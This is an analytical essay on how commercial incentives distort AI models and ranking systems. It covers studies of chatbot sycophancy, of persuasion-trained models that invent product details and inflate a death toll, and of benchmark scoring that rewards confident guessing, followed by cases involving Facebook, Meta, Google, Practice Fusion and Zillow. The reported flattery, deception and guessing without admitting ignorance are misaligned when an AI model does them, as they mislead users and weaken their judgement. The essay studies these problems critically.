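In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". This seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time.

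The models also endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had decided that the user was in the wrong. The models endorsed the user in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

The comparison with people is inexact. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with a verdict against the poster, and individual readers would have sided with some of the posters. The rates also exclude replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies took a clear side.

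Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being someone whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version:

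| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these results, so telling people that advice comes from an AI is unlikely to protect them. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests that one reason for the effect is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

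People rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction, which would discourage flattery only if users eventually connected a bad outcome with the advice. Someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn that the friend would have accepted the apology, and so may remain a satisfied user.

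These experiments measured participants' intentions immediately after one exchange, not whether anyone apologised. In the third experiment, the researchers could not know who was at fault, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. Because every participant got advice from one version or the other, the results do not show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no advice. The evidence that flattery changes people's judgement is still strong, since the effect appeared in all three experiments. The experiments are weaker evidence of how much current models flatter, because companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

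### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

A company might choose a reward other than the user's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience that the models were trying to persuade. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or stories for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

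The model wrote two pitches for each product. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 different customers, who commented on both pitches and chose one. The simpler training method trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, while the other also trained it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o checked the finished texts against the original product descriptions, biographies and news stories, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of its judgements.

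The table shows each gain next to the change in false or misleading texts for the same model and training method. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made the model no more persuasive.

| Task | Model | Trained on | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
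| Sales | Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
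| Social media | Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales example, the untrained model did not mention a watch case's material, but a trained version described it as soft silicone, which was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, a trained model raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. The share of campaign statements that were populist also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama.

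The paper's abstract overstates how closely persuasion and deception are linked. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3% increase raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is also a win rate of 56.3% among customers who had to choose one of two pitches, so it reflects customers moving from one seller to another rather than buying more.

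Most of the percentage increases start from very low rates. A 14% rise in Llama's misleading pitches amounts to about 3 more in 1,024. A rough calculation that treats each text as independent suggests that every sales and election increase in the table could be due to chance. The fact that the sales and election results all rose is some evidence of a real effect, although rows for the same model and task share a starting figure. The clearest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became more accurate.

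The low rates also show that most of the trained models' success came from something other than deception, perhaps livelier writing. Even if all the misleading pitches from the second Llama version had won, they would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to its win rate, which actually rose by 5.9 points. A company could therefore probably keep most of the benefit if it checked its pitches and removed the false ones, but it would have no reason to check if it measured only sales.

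#### What a simulated audience leaves out

El and Zou tested whether real people shared GPT-4o-mini's preferences between pitches, but only for the Llama model trained on sales choices and comments. People said they would be more likely to buy after reading the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulation captured which pitches appeal to people, at least for sales.

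However, neither audience bought anything. A real customer who read that a case was silicone and received a plastic one could return it and leave a bad review, and a seller that counted returns would be training its model on a different reward. The simulation therefore describes a seller that is paid for the sale and gets no later feedback from the customer. It fits a one-off purchase better than a subscription, and it fits an election campaign quite well, since voters cannot quickly reverse their choice.

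### How scoring rewards guessing

Language models also give false answers when nobody benefits from the falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that some errors are a natural statistical result of learning from text, because a model cannot always distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one. They blame the persistence of these errors on how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the expected scores are:

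Guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3  
"I don't know": 0

If a correct answer earns 1 point and wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both score 0, guessing has the higher expected score however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so admitting ignorance is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

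*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists several widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the tests that dominate public rankings are scored. They expect adding separate tests for false answers to help less, because developers would still gain more from guessing on all the other tests.

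#### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, developed the test, which asks factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The original version had 6,000 questions. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

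Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives most of the October figures below. Those marked "about" follow from the definitions.

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
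| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | 67 |

OpenAI's newest models guess at similar rates to Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures, like those for the two Claude models, are for the highest effort setting.

A high guessing rate does not necessarily make a model worse to use. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses far more readily than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it answers many more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess on. Fable comes out ahead on the net score, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are about level, with 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 for Fable and 58 − 3 × 4.6 ≈ 44 for Carbon. Carbon could be the better choice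 for someone checking the dose of a medicine, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. But newer models do not always guess less. On the current version, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon. These large differences between models of similar ability suggest that guessing depends heavily on how companies train them, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument but does not prove it. Artificial Analysis now includes this test in its overall ranking, so guessing can lower a model's position.

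Users could allow for guesses if they could recognise them from the wording, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% compared with 40%). Still, a reader given one right and one wrong answer, and judging by the wording alone, would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some questions did not specify their subject, so any direct answer required an assumption. Only 27 of 471 answers to these questions stated the assumption or noted that something was missing.

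### Advertising in chatbots

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to TechTactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out*. At first, only adults in the US on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan saw them. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Ads have a "sponsored" label and appear separately, below the answer. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and past responses to ads. Users of the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

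If OpenAI keeps to this policy, advertisers cannot buy recommendations inside answers, which rules out the most direct form of steering. But like any ad-funded service, OpenAI would still have an incentive to keep people coming back, and flattery made people more willing to return in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A company could therefore keep all ads out of its answers and still earn more from a model that agrees too much. Subscriptions create a similar but weaker incentive.

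OpenAI's statement describes its policy, not a test result. An outsider could check part of it by putting the same questions many times to accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers favoured advertisers. A difference would be strong evidence against the statement. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because both kinds of account may use the same model. If advertising revenue had influenced how OpenAI trained that model, the answers would have changed for everyone, including people who pay not to see ads.

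## Company documents, court cases and reported failures

A statement like OpenAI's describes what a company intends to do. A company's internal documents can show what it knew and what it chose when its interests conflicted with its users' interests, which experiments and audits can rarely show.

Internal documents are a poor guide to how often companies knowingly accept harm from their ranking systems. Suppose a company's staff write 10,000 memos about ranking in a year, and 20 of them describe a harm that managers decided to accept. A leaker or an opposing lawyer will publish the 20, and nobody outside can tell whether managers also turned down 5 other harmful changes or 500. Companies also influence what the public sees, by publishing favourable studies and by settling cases before more documents come out. Evidence in a trial is better tested than a leak, because each side can question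 the other's witnesses and supply missing context. But courts decide whether a particular defendant broke the law, not whether an industry makes its users worse off.

### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Facebook cited research that linked passive scrolling to lower well-being and conversation with friends to higher well-being, so the new objective looked like a better proxy for welfare than viewing time.

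Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents that described how the company measured meaningful interactions. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction earned 5 and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people interacting were.

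An angry comment counted as much as an affectionate one. In an invented example, a friend's baby photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. With a like worth 1 point and a comment worth 30, the photo scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A post attacking a politician has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25. The attack ranks higher even if all these predictions are accurate.

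Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80%. This is a single team's estimate, but it is evidence of how people who write for an audience respond when a whole platform changes its ranking, which Stray and colleagues' browser extension could not measure.

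The earlier documents seem to show accurate prediction of the wrong quantity. The later ones are harder to excuse because they show that Facebook knew about the side effects and still protected the measure that had caused them. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its models predicted would spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for posts about health and civic matters, but a 2020 memo recorded that Zuckerberg did not want to go further if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. Some documents also show that staff were worried in 2017 about falling comments and likes, so Facebook had a commercial reason for the original change as well as the one it announced.

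Facebook replied that people will find ways to exploit any ranking objective, that it employed staff to find and fix such problems, and that political divisions had been growing for decades before social media. The last point is true, but it does not answer the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded angry posts.

In one of its fixes, Facebook cut the weight on the angry emoji to zero in 2020. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reported from the same leak that users then saw less misinformation and less violent content, and were no less active on the site. Facebook could apparently have made this change years earlier without losing engagement.

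### Scam ads and a limit on lost revenue

Meta's treatment of fraudulent advertisers is the clearest known case in which revenue determined how a company used a prediction. Reuters (Horwitz, 2025) described internal documents from late 2024 in which Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion that year, about 10% of its revenue. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, according to Search Engine Journal.

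Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta banned advertisers only when that probability was at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below that level could keep advertising but had to pay more.

If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, banning them all would remove about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses. Under Meta's 95% threshold, all 100 stay and pay a higher price. That threshold is the best choice only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place (0.95/0.05 = 19). If the two mistakes were equally bad, the best threshold would be 50%. If a fraudster harmed users four times as much as a mistaken ban harmed an honest business, the best threshold would be 20%.

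Meta could set a high threshold for bans in good faith, because a mistaken ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for its customers. Charging suspected scammers more also makes some scams unprofitable. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests of the surcharge had led to fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. But the surcharge does not compensate people who lose money to the remaining scams, and Meta collects more from each scammer who pays it.

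The limit on lost revenue is stronger evidence about motive. Search Engine Journal reports that in the first half of 2025, Meta restricted its anti-scam work to measures that would cost no more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Half a year's income from the ads with clear signs of fraud would be about $3.5 billion. If Meta had lost the full price of every scam ad it removed, it could have removed less than 4% of them by value before reaching the limit. In practice, other advertisers would have bought some of the empty slots, so Meta could have removed more.

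Under these rules, a more accurate fraud model would have only partly helped users. It would have put more fraudsters above 95%, and Meta could have banned them with fewer mistakes. But once the bans had used up the $135 million, identifying another fraudster would not have led to another ban. Accurate ad targeting made matters worse for some users. Horwitz reported that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software chooses ads to match each user's apparent interests.

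Meta disputes this account. Stone said the documents ["present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams"], a reply that Infrastructure Brief also carries, and called the 10% figure a rough estimate that included many legitimate ads. Stone also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The documents include targets for reducing the share of revenue from such ads, so Meta was not indifferent to the problem, but they describe a plan to reduce fraud at a pace the company could afford.

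Reuters' later reporting on Chinese advertisers is consistent with that reading. According to Fortune (2025), Meta reinstated 4,000 suspended Chinese advertising agencies in late 2024, a move worth $240 million a year. About half of that money came from ads that broke Meta's own safety rules. Consultants hired by Meta concluded that its "own behavior and policies" were encouraging corruption in the Chinese advertising market, but Reuters reported that Meta largely ignored the consultants.

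### Google's study of worse search results

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google had carried out a study in 2020 to estimate what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and Mehta found that the study showed it would not lose search revenue.

Google handled about 90% of American searches in 2020, and its own study suggested that users would put up with a much worse service. This weakens the argument that long-run profit protects users.

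Google's decision to show fewer ads on mobile phones is compatible with this finding, because Google loses clicks when it shows bad ads, even if nobody leaves. It therefore had a financial reason to keep its ads useful, even if it had little financial reason to keep its other results good.

Mehta did not find that Google had made its results worse on purpose. The ruling described Google as the industry's highest-quality search engine, and Google cited that description when it announced that it would appeal. The study is evidence that Google could have neglected its users without losing money, but it does not show why Google kept investing. Possible reasons include pride in the product, fear of a future rival and the wish to attract advertisers.

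### The social media trials of 2026

Several American courts heard claims in 2026 that social media companies had designed their products to hook young people or had misled the public about the risks. Meta was a defendant in all of these cases:

| Case | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict on 24 March, judge's ruling on 6 August | $375 million, then another $567 million and changes to the platforms |
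| A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Verdict on 25 March | $6 million |
| Tennessee against Meta | Began on 27 July | Settled |
| 29 states against Meta, federal court in Oakland | Began on 18 August | Settled on 26 August for $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion |
| Teenagers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury selection in late October | Settled with all four companies by 2 November |

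#### The two verdicts

The woman in the first Los Angeles case, known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the award consisted of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Claims Journal (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled shortly before the trial.

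A "substantial factor" need not be the only or largest cause, and a verdict about one person does not show how many others the products harmed. The experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song is better evidence of how widespread unwanted use is. The jury also judged the products' design as a whole, so the verdict does not show the effect of ranking separately from that of notifications or endless scrolling.

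The New Mexico jury considered a different kind of harm, finding that Meta had misled consumers about safety and failed to protect young users from sexual predators (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Optimising for engagement may have contributed to that harm, but a company could also fail to stop predators on a chronological feed. The second stage of the case was more relevant to engagement. The judge ruled that Meta had helped to fuel a mental health crisis among the state's young people (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). The court ordered Meta to pay into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change how its platforms work for young users (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026).

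#### Meta's defence

Tennessee's attorney general argued that Meta's researchers had found harms to teenagers and that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's bottom line, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*.

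That is plausible up to a point, since parents may keep their children off an app with a bad reputation and advertisers may avoid it. But a witness for the defendant has an obvious reason to emphasise this, and even if safety and profit often align, that does not show what Meta did when they conflicted. The memo about Zuckerberg and resharing is more informative because it records a choice between the two.

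Instagram's top data scientist told the same jury that the company's goal was more "sessions" by teenagers, not more time, but admitted that their time in the app had been rising too (Law360, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). The distinction has some merit because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to start a session and the impulsive self prolongs it, so the number of sessions is a better sign of what users want than their length. But a teenager who opens Instagram because of a notification or fear of missing out has not made that kind of considered decision.

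The two sides also disagreed about the word "addiction". A Meta safety executive said she could not "rule out" that Instagram causes it but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The medical term matters less for user welfare than for the lawsuits, because people can use an app far more than they want to without meeting any clinical definition of addiction.

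In the federal trial, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company was obsessed with gaining users. He also said Meta's internal studies had found that harmful experiences among young users were much more common than the company admitted publicly. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the states then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly although very few teenagers used it. Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested offering breaks to find out whether people want to leave. A feature that hardly anyone turns on cannot show this, and it does little to help people who want to stop.

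#### What the settlement changes

The settlement ended the federal trial in its second week. It covers 51 states and territories, including Tennessee, and Meta continues to deny the allegations. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections. The minimum is about $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

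The changes to the platforms may matter more to users than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for people under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the setting;
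- no display of how many likes a post has received;
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts.

Only the last item directly concerns ranking, and it may have the least effect, because Cunningham and colleagues found that few users touch such controls. A daily limit applies to every teenager whose parents don't change it. It also works whatever the ranking optimises for, because even if Meta gets better at predicting what will keep a teenager watching, it cannot get more than two hours a day from them.

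If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said success depended on the other platforms following. A company that restricts its own service while its rivals do not may lose teenagers to them. Meta has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have paid for everyone to leave a platform together while refusing to leave on their own, which suggests that teenagers would accept a limit on all platforms more easily than a limit on one.

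Settlements make these cases harder to learn from. Zuckerberg had been due to testify in the federal trial, and no jury will now decide what the states' evidence proved. The second Los Angeles trial also ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported Meta's settlement on 30 October, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported Snap's three days later. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won.

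#### The appeals

The $6 million verdict is still open to challenge, although Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies' request for a new trial on 9 June. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Kuhl also rejected their argument under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The question is whether a claim about a feed's design is really a claim about the posts in it. Meta told MediaPost that the case was an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

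Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to Fortune (2026), and were to set out their arguments later. Google, which owns YouTube, maintains that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site. Thousands of other cases are pending, and if the companies win on Section 230, the ruling could block many similar lawsuits without settling whether their products harmed anyone.

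### Alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Payments from third parties can also distort software that professionals rely on. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from drug companies. The software displayed alerts during appointments, such as a reminder that a patient was due for a test.

In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker, later identified as Purdue Pharma, in return for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, which prompted doctors to assess patients' pain and then presented treatment options that included these drugs. It ran from 2016 to 2019, when the dangers of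 opioid addiction were already well known.

This was steering, and better prediction would not have prevented it. A more accurate model of which patients were in pain could have made the alert more effective at selling opioids. Doctors were unlikely to notice, because an alert about pain looks like ordinary medical advice. An outside audit like the one economists carried out on Amazon would have had the usual difficulty ruling out a legitimate reason for the pattern, but investigators in this case had records of the payment and its purpose.

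Under American law, a hotel site may take commission from the hotels it recommends, but taking money to recommend drugs that federal health programmes pay for is a crime. The ban removes the incentive, which is simpler than trying to detect its effect on each recommendation.

### Zillow's losses on its own forecasts

Zillow, an American property website, failed to predict home prices accurately, despite having a financial incentive to do so. In 2018 it began buying homes to resell within months, using software to help estimate what each would sell for. If it paid too much for a home, it bore the loss.

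In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business, which lost $881 million that year, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

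Zillow could lose money buying houses even if its price forecasts were right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose three houces will each resell for $300,000, and Zillow's software leads it to offer $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000. The average error is zero. If the owners know what their homes are worth and refuse anything lower, Zillow buys only the second and third houses. It breaks even on one and loses $20,000 on the other, an average loss of $10,000 before repairs and fees. Greater accuracy would therefore have been worth a great deal to Zillow. In this example, offers of $295,000, $300,000 and $305,000 would reduce the average loss to $2,500.

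Zillow's home-buying losses may have resulted from its managers' decisions as well as its software. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company had raised its offers above its pricing system's initial suggestions to buy more homes and catch up with a rival. Even a company that loses money on its own mistakes can overrule a forecast when it wants to grow quickly. Owners who sold to Zillow at inflated prices benefited.
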